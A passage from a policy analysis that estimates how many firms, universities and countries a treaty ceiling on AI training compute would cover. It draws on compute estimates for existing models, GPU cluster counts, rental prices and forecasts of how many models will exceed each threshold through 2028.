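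Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2 Thinking perform about equally well, scoring 145.3 and 145.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into a single score. If the estimates are right, Alibaba used about three and a half times as much compute to train Qwen3-Max as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking. A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would have blocked Alibaba's model but allowed Moonshot's, whereas a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have blocked both.

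The count of twenty developers is a minimum, because Epoch AI's table covers only models with benchmark results and has no compute figures for many of those. It lists Cohere, a Canadian company, without a compute figure, so Canada is not one of the five countries counted. Microsoft's Phi-4 is just below the line, at 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI has made a particular effort to find Chinese models but acknowledges that its coverage of them may still be worse than for other countries.

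Revisions can also greatly change the estimate of a developer's training compute. When Epoch searched for models above 10^25 FLOP, it treated 01.AI's Yi-Lightning as just under that level. The later table lists it at 1.5 × 10^24, with the figure labelled "confident". 01.AI stays on the list at 10^24 but no longer looks close to crossing 10^25.

### Universities and national programmes

Companies train most large models. In its April 2024 survey of 81 models above 10^23 FLOP, Epoch AI attributed 71 (88 per cent) to industry, two to academia, two to government institutions and six to collaborations between industry and academia. The *Research and Development* chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index found that industry produced over 90 per cent of notable models in 2025. The two percentages cover different sets of models, so they do not show whether industry's share has grown.

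Some public projects are large, however. In Epoch's 2024 survey, the downloadable model with the most training compute was Falcon-180B, from the Abu Dhabi institute. Several other public and academic projects have since passed 10^24 FLOP, by the rule of thumb and their developers' published parameter and token counts. None of those considered here reached 10^25 FLOP.

Switzerland's Apertus came closest. In 2025 two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained its larger version with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It has 70 billion parameters, and the training data came to about 15 trillion tokens:

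6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A successor to Apertus trained with 60 per cent more compute would cross 10^25 FLOP, making Apertus the first university-led project on the list to do so.

In the United States, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, develops the OLMo models and publishes their weights, data and code. Epoch AI estimates that OLMo 2 13B, which Ai2 built with the University of Washington and New York University, took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The larger OLMo 2 32B was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, which works out to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If that figure is even modestly too high, the model falls under MIRI's ceiling.

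Japan's National Institute of Informatics leads the LLM-jp project. Training the project's 172-billion-parameter model on about 2.1 trillion tokens took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. In August 2025, South Korea's government chose five consortia, all led by companies, to build national base models. One of the lead companies, LG AI Research, had already trained EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 14 trillion tokens, using about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

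India was further from the ceiling in 2025. Its government chose the start-up Sarvam that April to build a national model, but the 24-billion-parameter model Sarvam released a month later was a post-trained version of a Mistral model. A ceiling on new base models would not have covered it or Tülu 3 70B, which Ai2 and the University of Washington made by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Post-training lets universities and smaller countries work with large models without paying for a large training run.

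Adding Apertus, Ai2, LLM-jp and LG to the 20 developers in Epoch's data gives 24 developers at 10^24 FLOP. Switzerland, Japan and South Korea bring the number of countries to eight. LG is the only company among the four additions.

### Whose model is it?

These tallies assign each model to one main developer and each developer to the country of its headquarters. Other rules give different answers, especially for Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. DeepMind began as a British company and is still based in London, but its parent company is American. In the 2024 survey, Epoch AI found six large models developed exclusively in the United Kingdom, all by DeepMind. It classed DeepMind's models from after the April 2023 merger with Google's Californian team as multinational.

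Our World in Data counts a model once for every country in which its authors' institutions are located. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, instead divides a multinational model's compute equally among the countries involved. All six Google models on the list of 33 come from Google DeepMind, so the choice of rule matters:

| Rule | United States | United Kingdom | Sum over all countries |
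|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the parent company | 26 | 0 | 33 |
| Full count for each country | 26 | 6 | 39 |
| Equal split | 23 | 3 | 33 |

Either of the last two rules would raise the number of countries at 10^25 from four to five, but training compute would still be concentrated in two of them. Poleg's chart, which runs to August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch's database of notable models. A treaty would need its own rule for attributing models to countries, because Britain could reasonably claim jurisdiction over researchers in London, and the United States over their employer.

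Joint projects also make it unclear which universities to count. Epoch AI lists Tsinghua University in Beijing as co-developer, with Zhipu, of GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6, at about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP each. Tsinghua is therefore an actor at a 10^24 FLOP threshold if every partner counts, but not if only the organisation that paid for the run counts, which was probably Zhipu. Academic partners are more common on much smaller models, such as NVILA-8B, which Nvidia made with five universities in the United States and China using only 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP.

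Some of these developers are owned by states. Aramco counts as a company here, but the Saudi state is both its main owner and its regulator, and a treaty signed by Saudi Arabia would bind it in both roles. The Abu Dhabi institute, the Swiss universities and the Japanese institute are public bodies. Counting Aramco, four states could therefore be said to have trained a model above 10^24 FLOP themselves. The Chinese state also invests in private companies. According to Quartz, government guidance funds have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000. This gives the government influence over those firms beyond ordinary regulation, but does not make them public bodies.

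### Dozens of firms, universities and states?

The phrase combines three claims, which become true at different compute levels or not at all. In the table, "dozens" means at least 24. The figures run to the end of 2025, except the country count at 10^23 FLOP, which comes from Epoch AI's April 2024 survey.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Developers | Universities involved | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 3 or 4 | None | 1 |
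| 10^25 | 13 | None | 4 |
| 10^24 | At least 24 | At least 3 | At least 8 |
| 10^23 | More than 30 | At least 6 | 18 |

At 10^25 FLOP, the claim was false for all three groups. At 10^24, it was barely true for developers: 24 had crossed that level by the end of 2025, counting only models with compute estimates. Better estimates could remove one or two of them, but the true number is probably higher because so many models are missing from the public data. At 10^23, the claim about developers clearly holds, even though the figure in the table counts university partners as well as firms.

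Few universities have trained models at these scales. The three at 10^24 FLOP are ETH Zurich, EPFL and Tsinghua. At 10^23 FLOP, joint projects add Peking University, the University of Washington and New York University. Many more universities study and adapt large models, but a ceiling on new training runs would not stop that work.

The claim about states also fails at every level. Of the 18 countries counted at 10^23 FLOP, at least five were only partners in joint projects. Of the 81 models in the 2024 survey, 43 came from the United States, 19 from China, six from Britain and ten from other single countries, while three were multinational. Those ten models came from at most ten countries, so at most 13 countries produced a model alone.

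European estimates of the number of firms are similar. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) stated that "a handful of companies" were developing models with systemic risk, a category that the EU presumes to begin at 10^25 FLOP. In July 2025 the independent experts who led the drafting of the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers, put the number at about five to fifteen providers. Twelve or thirteen developers would fit that range, but partly by coincidence, because the experts assumed that the rules would cover only the most advanced models and warned that a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP might soon catch many others. Their figure also covers only the EU market, which some of the Chinese developers may not serve.

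### Newcomers in 2026

DeepSeek and Moonshot are the new developers most likely to have crossed 10^25 FLOP in 2026. China AI Dispatch's *The Dark Pool* reports that nine Chinese companies released frontier or near-frontier models that April, including DeepSeek V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with 1 trillion. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3, which scaling01 describes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* as a bit less than twice the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

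Total parameter count is a poor guide to the training compute of mixture-of-experts models. Only a small part of such a network processes each token, and the rule of thumb for estimating compute counts only that part. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters and Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion, but both use 17 billion per token. Epoch AI estimates that Maverick took 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Scout, the smaller model, took 4.1 × 10^24. The difference must come mostly from the amount of training data.

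A rough calculation suggests that DeepSeek V4's training compute was close to 10^25 FLOP. If V4 used about 4 per cent of its parameters per token, the same share as Maverick, it had 68 billion active parameters and would have reached 10^25 FLOP after about 25 trillion tokens. That amount is realistic, since Epoch's estimate for Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 implies about 36 trillion. If V4 used only half Maverick's share, it would have needed about 49 trillion tokens and might well have stayed below the ceiling.

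Kimi K3 is a stronger candidate because it is larger. If it used the same share of its parameters per token as Maverick, its training would have crossed 10^25 FLOP after roughly 13 trillion tokens. If both companies crossed that threshold, the total would be fifteen developers, still in four countries.

Outsiders may struggle to confirm new cases because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing such details for several of their largest systems, according to the United Nations University. The European Commission should have better information, at least about models for the EU market, because providers must notify it when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to its *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

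The number of models above 10^25 is likely to grow faster than the number of developers. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold in the coming months. At 2.75 models per developer, two dozen developers would have about 66 models, compared with perhaps forty-odd at the end of 2025. A busy year could add that many models, and the claim about dozens of firms would then be true at 10^25 as well. But that assumes new developers keep arriving at the same rate, and Alibaba was the only new one in Epoch's data for the second half of 2025. The other large models from those months, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came from companies that had already passed 10^25.

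## How many other organisations could carry out such a run?

A treaty that bound only the thirteen developers known to have passed 10^25 FLOP would leave everyone else free to train such a model. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. Those estimates are about the frontier, and a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP is well behind it. By the end of 2025, at least 37 named organisations in 13 countries had either trained a model within a factor of ten of that level or owned a computer large enough for such a run.

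### Chips, power and money

At 40 per cent utilisation, an Nvidia H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ≈ 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds ≈ 7 million chip-hours

Finishing the run in 100 days (2,400 hours) takes about 2,900 chips. A developer could also use 800 chips for a year or 10,000 chips for a month.

For comparison, Epoch AI's table of computing clusters cites an estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for 90 to 100 days. Together, those chips were as fast as about 7,900 H100s.

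Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) estimates power draw by multiplying a chip's rated power by 1.82 to cover other computing equipment, then by a factor for cooling and other losses, recently about 1.1. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so each one needs about 1.4 kilowatts in all. The 2,900 chips would draw about 4 megawatts, roughly as much as 4,000 American homes.

Rental prices vary a great deal with the contract. For mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an H100 price of $2.74 an hour for completed rentals from specialist cloud companies and a median advertised rate of $3.53. Nvidia's newer B200 does about 2.3 times as much work per hour. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists its price as $3.68 in April 2026, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300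 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an "implied" price of $9.52 for 28 November. These two prices come from different measures, so the gap between them is not a reliable guide to how much prices rose.

The table applies these prices to a 100-day run at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Run (FLOP) | H100s | Power | Rent | B200s | Power | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 MW | $1.9–2.5 million | 130 | 0.3 MW | $1.1–2.9 million |
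| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 MW | $19–25 million | 1,300 | 2.6 MW | $11–29 million |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 41 MW | $190–250 million | 13,000 | 26 MW | $110–290 million |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 410 MW | $1.9–2.5 billion | 130,000 | 260 MW | $1.1–2.9 billion |

The B200 was the cheaper option for the run at its April price, but at its November price it was more expensive than an H100 at October rates, and the newer B300, at $10.85 an hour, would have cost about the same as the B200 for the whole run. These figures cover only the final run, not staff, data, failed attempts or preliminary experiments.

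MIRI's estimate of a million dollars for a 10^24 FLOP run is about half the H100 figure in the table, mainly because of its hardware assumptions. Scher and colleagues used October 2025 prices for B200s from the cloud company CoreWeave and assumed 50 per cent utilisation at 8-bit precision, which doubles the chips' peak speed compared with 16-bit. On those assumptions, the run takes about 123,000 chip-hours, so a million dollars implies a price of roughly $8 an hour. At the November 2026 price, the same run would cost $1.2 million. On H100s, with the same utilisation and precision, it would cost about $770,000, so MIRI's estimate still holds for a team that can train at 8-bit precision, which takes more care than 16-bit.

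Buying the hardware costs several times as much as renting it for one run. Scher and colleagues price sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 2,900 would cost about $91 million. But the owner would keep the chips and could use them for another run every hundred days.

### Who has a large enough computer?

Epoch AI's cluster table, with data to mid-2025, measures each cluster in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its speed. It includes 38 existing clusters of at least 4,500 H100-equivalents, each apparently on a single site. That count excludes likely duplicates, earlier phases of clusters that have since grown, and an Aramco cluster in Saudi Arabia whose chips are designed only for running models. Even the smallest of the 38 could perform 10^25 operations in about 65 days at 40 per cent utilisation, or within 100 days at 26 per cent.

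| Run (FLOP) | H100-equivalents for 100 days | Known clusters large enough, mid-2025 | Owners | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | Far more than 38 | Not counted | Not counted |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | At least 38 | 18 named, plus one to seven in China | At least 9 |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | None | None | None |

Twenty-three of the 38 are in the United States and seven are in China. Germany, Switzerland, Britain, Spain, Norway, Finland and Japan have one each, and the cloud company Sesterce has one somewhere in the Nordic countries. Epoch hides the names of Chinese systems and rounds their sizes, so the seven in China could have anywhere from one to seven owners.

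We have no comparable count at 10^24 FLOP, because Epoch includes recent clusters only if they have at least 1,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times what such a run needs. Scher and colleagues argue that verification is practical partly because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. A run at 10^25 FLOP just about fits that description, but a run at their proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP needs only a few hundred chips.

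The seven clusters large enough for 10^26 FLOP belonged to xAI, Meta, Microsoft (for OpenAI), Oracle, Tesla, CoreWeave and the US Department of Energy. The 100-day limit affects this count more than the count at 10^25 FLOP. Two other Meta clusters would each need about 119 days for 10^26 FLOP, and Germany's Jupiter supercomputer would need about 124, so a slightly longer limit would add a second country. xAI's Colossus, in its mid-2025 form, would have needed about 146 days for 10^27 FLOP.

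Eight of the 38 clusters are public supercomputers, and several of them serve universities.

| Supercomputer | Country | H100-equivalents | Days for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | United States | 44,000 | 7 |
| Jupiter | Germany | 24,000 | 12 |
| Alps | Switzerland | 11,000 | 27 |
| Frontier | United States | 7,300 | 40 |
| ABCI 3.0 | Japan | 6,100 | 48 |
| Isambard-AI | United Kingdom | 5,400 | 54 |
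| Tuolumne | United States | 4,600 | 64 |
| MareNostrum 5 | Spain | 4,500 | 65 |

The table understates Frontier's speed for this purpose, because Epoch rates every chip at its fastest number format and Frontier's chips are no faster at 8 bits than at 16. Frontier matches about 14,600 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, which would cut the run to 20 days. It has been operating since May 2022, so a government laboratory had enough hardware for a model of this size before OpenAI released GPT-4.

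Many research groups share these computers. To reach 10^25 FLOP on Alps, someone would have to reserve the whole machine for four weeks or a quarter of it for about four months. A professor could hardly do that without the agreement of the centre, and perhaps of the government that pays for it. The actor capable of such a run is therefore probably the state or the national centre, even where the researchers work at universities.

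European policy is likely to widen this group. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025) describes a planned network of 19 "AI Factories" for researchers, start-ups and smaller companies, with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each. A full-size site could complete a 10^25 run in 12 days, so a ceiling at that level would prohibit longer runs that use the whole site. The EU also plans five larger clusters, which Epoch lists at about 100,000 H100-equivalents each, enough for a 10^26 run in a month.

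As of mid-2025, Epoch also listed clusters large enough for 10^25 FLOP due by the end of 2026 in France, Italy, India, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. If all of them opened on time, the number of places with such clusters would rise from nine to at least 17. Data centres are often delayed, so 17 is better read as an upper estimate for these projects.

### How much is missing from the list?

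Epoch's table omits most of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the database, which it has since deprecated in favour of one on data centres, covered 10 to 20 per cent of global cluster performance in March 2025. If the missing clusters had the same mix of sizes as the known ones, there would have been 190 to 380 clusters large enough for 10^25 FLOP. This is only a rough guide, because journalists and companies tend to publicise the biggest clusters and the mix is therefore probably different.

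The database probably misses a smaller share of owners than of clusters, because much of the capacity it left out belonged to companies already known to be capable of such a run. Epoch estimates that it covered 43 per cent of Meta's capacity, 20 per cent of Microsoft's, 10 per cent of that of Amazon's cloud business, and under 4 per cent of Google's own AI chips. China is an exception, because the database covered only about 2 per cent of the Nvidia chips designed for sale there, and some of the missing chips may belong to firms or agencies that appear on no list of developers.

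Counting only single-site systems also leaves out some capable actors. In November 2023 Google ran one training job on 50,944 of its TPU v5e chips, which together were about as fast as 10,000 H100s, and Epoch could not tell whether they were all in one place. Epoch also lists a Chinese system of about 30,000 H100-equivalents spread over several sites. If the connections between the sites are good enough, its owner might be able to carry out a 10^26 FLOP run, in which case the United States was not the only country with hardware on that scale.

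The total stock of chips gives a very generous upper limit on the number of runs. According to The Decoder, Epoch's sales data put the world's AI computing capacity above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. That would be enough for about 5,000 simultaneous 100-day runs of 10^25 FLOP, or about 50 of 10^27 FLOP. But most of those chips are used for other work, and five large cloud companies held around 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

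At the largest sites, a run of 10^25 FLOP is a small job. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard gives SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent utilisation, the whole site could in principle perform 10^25 operations in under five hours:

10^25 ÷ (1.5 × 10^6 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 17,000 seconds

A site that could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in two days would need about three weeks for one of 10^27. A 10^25 run could not use all of the site's chips efficiently, because splitting a fairly small job into that many pieces leaves the chips waiting for one another. But one per cent of the site could finish it in about 20 days, so the owner could break the ceiling without building, buying or renting anything.

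### Renting instead of owning

Five of the 18 named owners (Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius, NexGen and Sesterce) mainly rent chips to others, and Microsoft and Google also run large clouds. Counting owners therefore misses their customers. Magic, an American start-up, rented 8,000 H100s from Google, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in 37 days. Cohere and xAI have both used a 16,384-chip Oracle cluster. Poolside, another start-up, said a funding round had let it expand its training cluster to 10,000 chips, though Epoch could not establish whether it owned or rented them. None of Magic, Cohere and Poolside is on the list of developers known to have passed 10^25 FLOP.

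In principle, almost any well-funded organisation could carry out such a run. Renting 800 H100s on a one-year contract at $2.35 per chip per hour, the going rate in March 2026, would cost $16.5 million, and the cluster would perform 10^25 operations in that year. SemiAnalysis's published prices for longer contracts assume that the customer pays 25 per cent in advance, which here would be about $4 million. That is a lot of money for a university department but not for a government, a large company or a start-up with serious investors.

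Supply was a bigger obstacle than price in early 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, reports that one-year H100 contracts rose almost 40 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, and that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some were bidding $14 an hour for B200s at Amazon. At that price, a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about $43 million.

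A newcomer who wanted 2,900 chips at short notice that spring would probably have failed to get them, whatever the budget. Established developers had much less trouble because they had signed four- or five-year contracts for whole clusters. A typical large deal covers 50 megawatts, or about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which could do 10^25 FLOP in about five days. SemiAnalysis helps to arrange chip rentals and sells data on the market, so it has some interest in publicising a shortage. Demand seems to have still been strong in October, when the transaction price was 4.6 per cent higher than a month earlier, according to EconoTimes.

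A treaty might end the shortage that now limits how many actors could carry out such a run. If a ceiling stopped the leading developers from doing large runs, they would need fewer chips for training, and some of their capacity could come onto the rental market. Demand for running existing models might absorb all of that capacity, but negotiators could not count on that.

### Data, engineers and working code

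Besides chips and money, a developer needs text to train on, people to run the job, and software that keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks. There is little direct evidence on how much these requirements limit the number of developers, and much of the evidence has to come from comparing the organisations that have the hardware with those that have used it for such a run.

Of the 18 named owners with large enough clusters in mid-2025, only four (xAI, Meta, Google and Nvidia) are among the thirteen developers known to have passed 10^25 FLOP. The other fourteen are six cloud companies, six public bodies, Tesla and Imbue. Imbue, an American start-up, announced a cluster of nearly 10,000 H100s in September 2023. The cluster could have performed 10^25 operations in about a month, but Imbue has no known model trained with that much compute. Tesla had 50,000 H100s but used them for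 self-driving cars and robots.

Lack of interest explains much of that gap at least as well as lack of ability does. Cloud companies leave the training to their customers, and public centres divide their time among many projects. Tesla had no obvious need for a giant language model. Imbue is the most suggestive case of missing ability, but even it may have decided that smaller models served it better. An organisation's interest can also change faster than its ability.

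Data does not seem to be a firm barrier. By the rule of thumb, a developer with 15 trillion tokens, the amount behind the Swiss model Apertus, would reach 10^25 FLOP with a model of 111 billion parameters:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^11

Apertus has 70 billion parameters, so its developers could have reached 10^25 FLOP by training a larger model on the same data. A newcomer could also start from the Allen Institute for AI's public data and code. With the roughly 6 trillion tokens used for OLMo 2 32B, a model would need about 280 billion parameters to reach 10^25 FLOP, which would be an unusual and probably wasteful balance between parameters and data. The code may also need substantial changes to run well on a model nine times the size of OLMo 2 32B.

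Engineering skill matters more, though partly because it lowers the cost. A team that achieved 20 per cent utilisation would need 14 million H100-hours for 10^25 FLOP, or about $38 million at the October 2026 price, while a team that reached 60 per cent would pay about $13 million. Crashes and restarts would add to an inexperienced team's costs. SemiAnalysis notes that the leading AI companies often rent bare machines because they have the expertise to customise more of the software themselves. A less experienced customer would depend more on the cloud company's staff.

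Inflection's record suggests that a start-up could overcome these obstacles as early as 2023. It trained Inflection-2 with 10^25 FLOP on 5,000 H100s, which would take about 58 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Not every start-up could have done the same, because Inflection had well-known founders and close ties to Nvidia. But open training code and published methods have improved a lot since then.

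Which organisations count as capable also depends on the purpose of the ceiling. An unskilled developer who trained a mediocre model above the ceiling would break the treaty, but the model might give little help with weapons development. The scarcity of good engineers therefore reduces the danger from newcomers more than it reduces the number who could break the treaty, and inspectors would have to deal with everyone who could break it.

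The best evidence of skill is a successful run somewhat below the ceiling. At least 24 developers had passed 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2025, including the thirteen above 10^25, so eleven more had code and data that worked at a tenth of the ceiling or more. Adding the owners of large enough clusters who were not among the 24 gives the total of 37 named organisations. The 13 countries are those where the developers are based or the clusters are located. Some of the 37, such as the smaller cloud companies, might never train a model themselves, but the total leaves out their customers and every owner whose name Epoch withholds.

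The same method gives a much smaller group for a frontier-only cap at 10^26 FLOP. By the end of 2025, three or four developers had probably passed that level, and six other organisations owned a cluster that could reach it in 100 days. That makes about ten organisations, all American. Runs of 10^26 FLOP have since become routine for the owners of sites such as Colossus 2, but a newcomer renting the computing power would still need about 29,000 H100s and about $200 million.

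## How would the number covered change over time?

Training runs keep getting larger, so a fixed ceiling covers more of them every year. In April 2025 Kumar and Manning forecast that 165 models would be above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 103 to 306. A month later Epoch AI forecast more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030. Neither forecast accounts for developers changing their plans because of regulation, so neither estimates how many models would exceed these thresholds if a ceiling were in place.

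A ceiling tied to weapons uplift would have to fall over time, because better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Each reduction would cover more developers.

### How the forecasts work

Kumar and Manning start from the total computation that AI will use, for training and everything else. Total training compute in Epoch's records had grown 6.3-fold a year, while an outside forecast of AI computing implied 3.4-fold annual growth. They give the outside forecast three times the weight, which yields 4.1-fold growth a year. They then assign 40 per cent of the total to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

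Next, Kumar and Manning divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest run take about 90 per cent of the compute, and models in the next factor of ten take about 9 per cent. The simulation draws models at random from each size range until the models use up that range's compute. Kumar and Manning run it 1,000 times, varying the growth rate, the division among sizes and the largest run's share of compute.

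Epoch AI starts from the largest run and works down. It multiplies the money invested in the biggest cluster by the computing speed that a dollar buys, and then by the length of the run. In early 2025 a leading cluster cost about $3 billion. At $36,000 for each installed H100, the middle of Epoch's price range, that buys about 83,000 chips. Running them for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation gives

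(8.3 × 10^4) × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP

which is the right order of magnitude for Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26. In Epoch's median scenario the largest run then grows 4.6 times a year, mostly because investment triples annually. The number of notable models released each year grows by 18 per cent, and the number within a factor of ten of the largest run by 11 per cent. Epoch draws each model's compute from the historical spread of run sizes, adjusted to fit those totals.

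The table gives the median forecasts, with Kumar and Manning's 90 per cent intervals in brackets. It treats Epoch's figures "by 2026" and "by 2028" as applying to the start of those years.

| End of year | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI | Above 10^27, Kumar and Manning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | About 30 | 2 (0–5) |
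| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | | 27 (9–56) |
| 2029 | | | 235 | |

Epoch also modelled a conservative scenario, with 61 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, and an aggressive one, with 528. Investment in the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion in the conservative scenario and reaches $1 trillion in the aggressive one, where training alone would need about 700 gigawatts of power in 2030. Epoch thinks the evidence points to around 100 gigawatts for all AI data centres by then. It calls the aggressive scenario plausible but unlikely, so the top of its range deserves less weight than the bottom.

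Kumar and Manning's intervals contain every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but that is a weak test because they fitted the model to data from those years. Their estimate for 2024 is more impressive, at 23 models above 10^25 FLOP against the 24 Epoch had found, although they had entered the size of that year's largest model by hand. Epoch tested its own method by hiding all data after 2022 and predicting the number of new models in 2024. Its predictions for the four highest thresholds were off by five models on average, and by 8.5 when Epoch hid all data after 2019.

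Both forecasts count only notable models, so they miss more models as the frontier moves further above the threshold. By the end of 2028, the frontier will probably be two or three orders of magnitude above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch thinks that at that distance the true total could be four or more times the number of notable models. If it were four times, Kumar and Manning's count of 165 models would rise to 660.

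### The record so far

The forecasts for the end of 2025 were fairly accurate. A rough extrapolation from Epoch's mid-2025 list puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP in the low forties, close to the median forecast of 45. Public estimates put three to six models above 10^26 FLOP, depending on how many speculative figures one accepts. That is fewer than either median forecast, but models with no compute estimate could account for the difference.

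Nobody has published a count that could test the forecasts for the end of 2026. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has no entries from after mid-2025. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to appear in 2026. If only twenty of them have, the total is above 60, which is inside Kumar and Manning's interval.

The indirect evidence is mixed. According to Epoch AI's November dashboard, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The lower of Kumar and Manning's two growth rates assumes that chip stocks grow 2.25-fold a year, so hardware seems to be growing roughly as fast as that rate requires. But developers may be using less of it for big training runs. Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If companies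 are putting more of their chips into experiments and running existing models, Kumar and Manning's figure of 40 per cent for training released models is too high, and so are their counts.

### Existing models, prevented runs and runs just below the ceiling

Epoch AI says it does not account for the effect of regulation on the number of models above a threshold. Kumar and Manning say that even the EU's rules and the American export rules of the time, neither of which banned large runs, could make companies less willing to release models above the thresholds, which would make their forecast too high. A ban would have a much larger effect, so the forecast totals need to be divided up before they can be used to estimate what a treaty would cover.

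Kumar and Manning's medians show how many models would already exceed a ceiling that took effect in January 2027 and, by subtraction, roughly how many more would have exceeded it by the end of 2028 without the ceiling.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Models already above it | Further models it would prevent by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 77 | 88 |
| 10^26 | 24 | 57 |
| 10^27 | 2 | 25 |

Most of the drafts would allow existing models to stay in use. MIRI would separately limit post-training on them to 10^23 FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The number of existing models also depends on when a heavily post-trained model counts as new. Both forecasts start from base models, whereas EU guidelines treat a modified model as distinct once the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

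The number of prevented runs shows how much development states would give up. A cap at 10^26 FLOP is broader by this measure than it looked in 2025, when it would have affected three or four companies. Over two years it would prevent about two thirds as many models as a cap at 10^25. Kumar and Manning expect 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, about as many as they expect above 10^25 by the end of 2026. A fixed cap at 10^26 would therefore delay broad coverage by about two years, and only a cap at 10^27 would stay fairly narrow through 2028.

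Neither forecast includes the additional runs that a ceiling would push just below it. Developers barred from training at 5 × 10^25 FLOP could still train at 9 × 10^24, and many probably would. If half of the 88 prevented models were replaced by smaller ones in that range, that would add 44 runs over two years to those already happening there. The number could be higher, because Grok 4's training compute would be enough for fifty runs of 10^25 FLOP. Runs just below the ceiling need the closest monitoring because outside estimates of training compute are often off by a factor of two or more, so a run at 9 × 10^24 is hard to distinguish from an illegal one at 1.5 × 10^25.

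### Cheaper chips

Epoch AI's dashboard shows that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch's 2025 forecast assumed about 30 per cent a year. At the faster rate, a 10^25 FLOP run that costs $20 million today would cost about $9 million in two years and $4 million in four.

Rental prices don't follow this trend closely, and a shortage pushed them up in 2026. Over several years, though, cheaper hardware should make training runs at a fixed ceiling affordable for organisations that could not have paid for one when states signed the treaty. Most of these organisations will never attempt such a run, but the treaty still has to give the other parties some assurance that they haven't.

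### Better algorithms and data

Hardware prices determine who can reach the ceiling, but what a model trained just below it can do depends on algorithms and data. For weapons uplift, the relevant measure is the rate of "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls.

The older estimates are around threefold a year. The standard reference, a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only the initial training run. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that gives a range of two to six times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold, based on the falling price of running open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. But this measures the cost of using a model, which may not fall at the same rate as the cost of training one.

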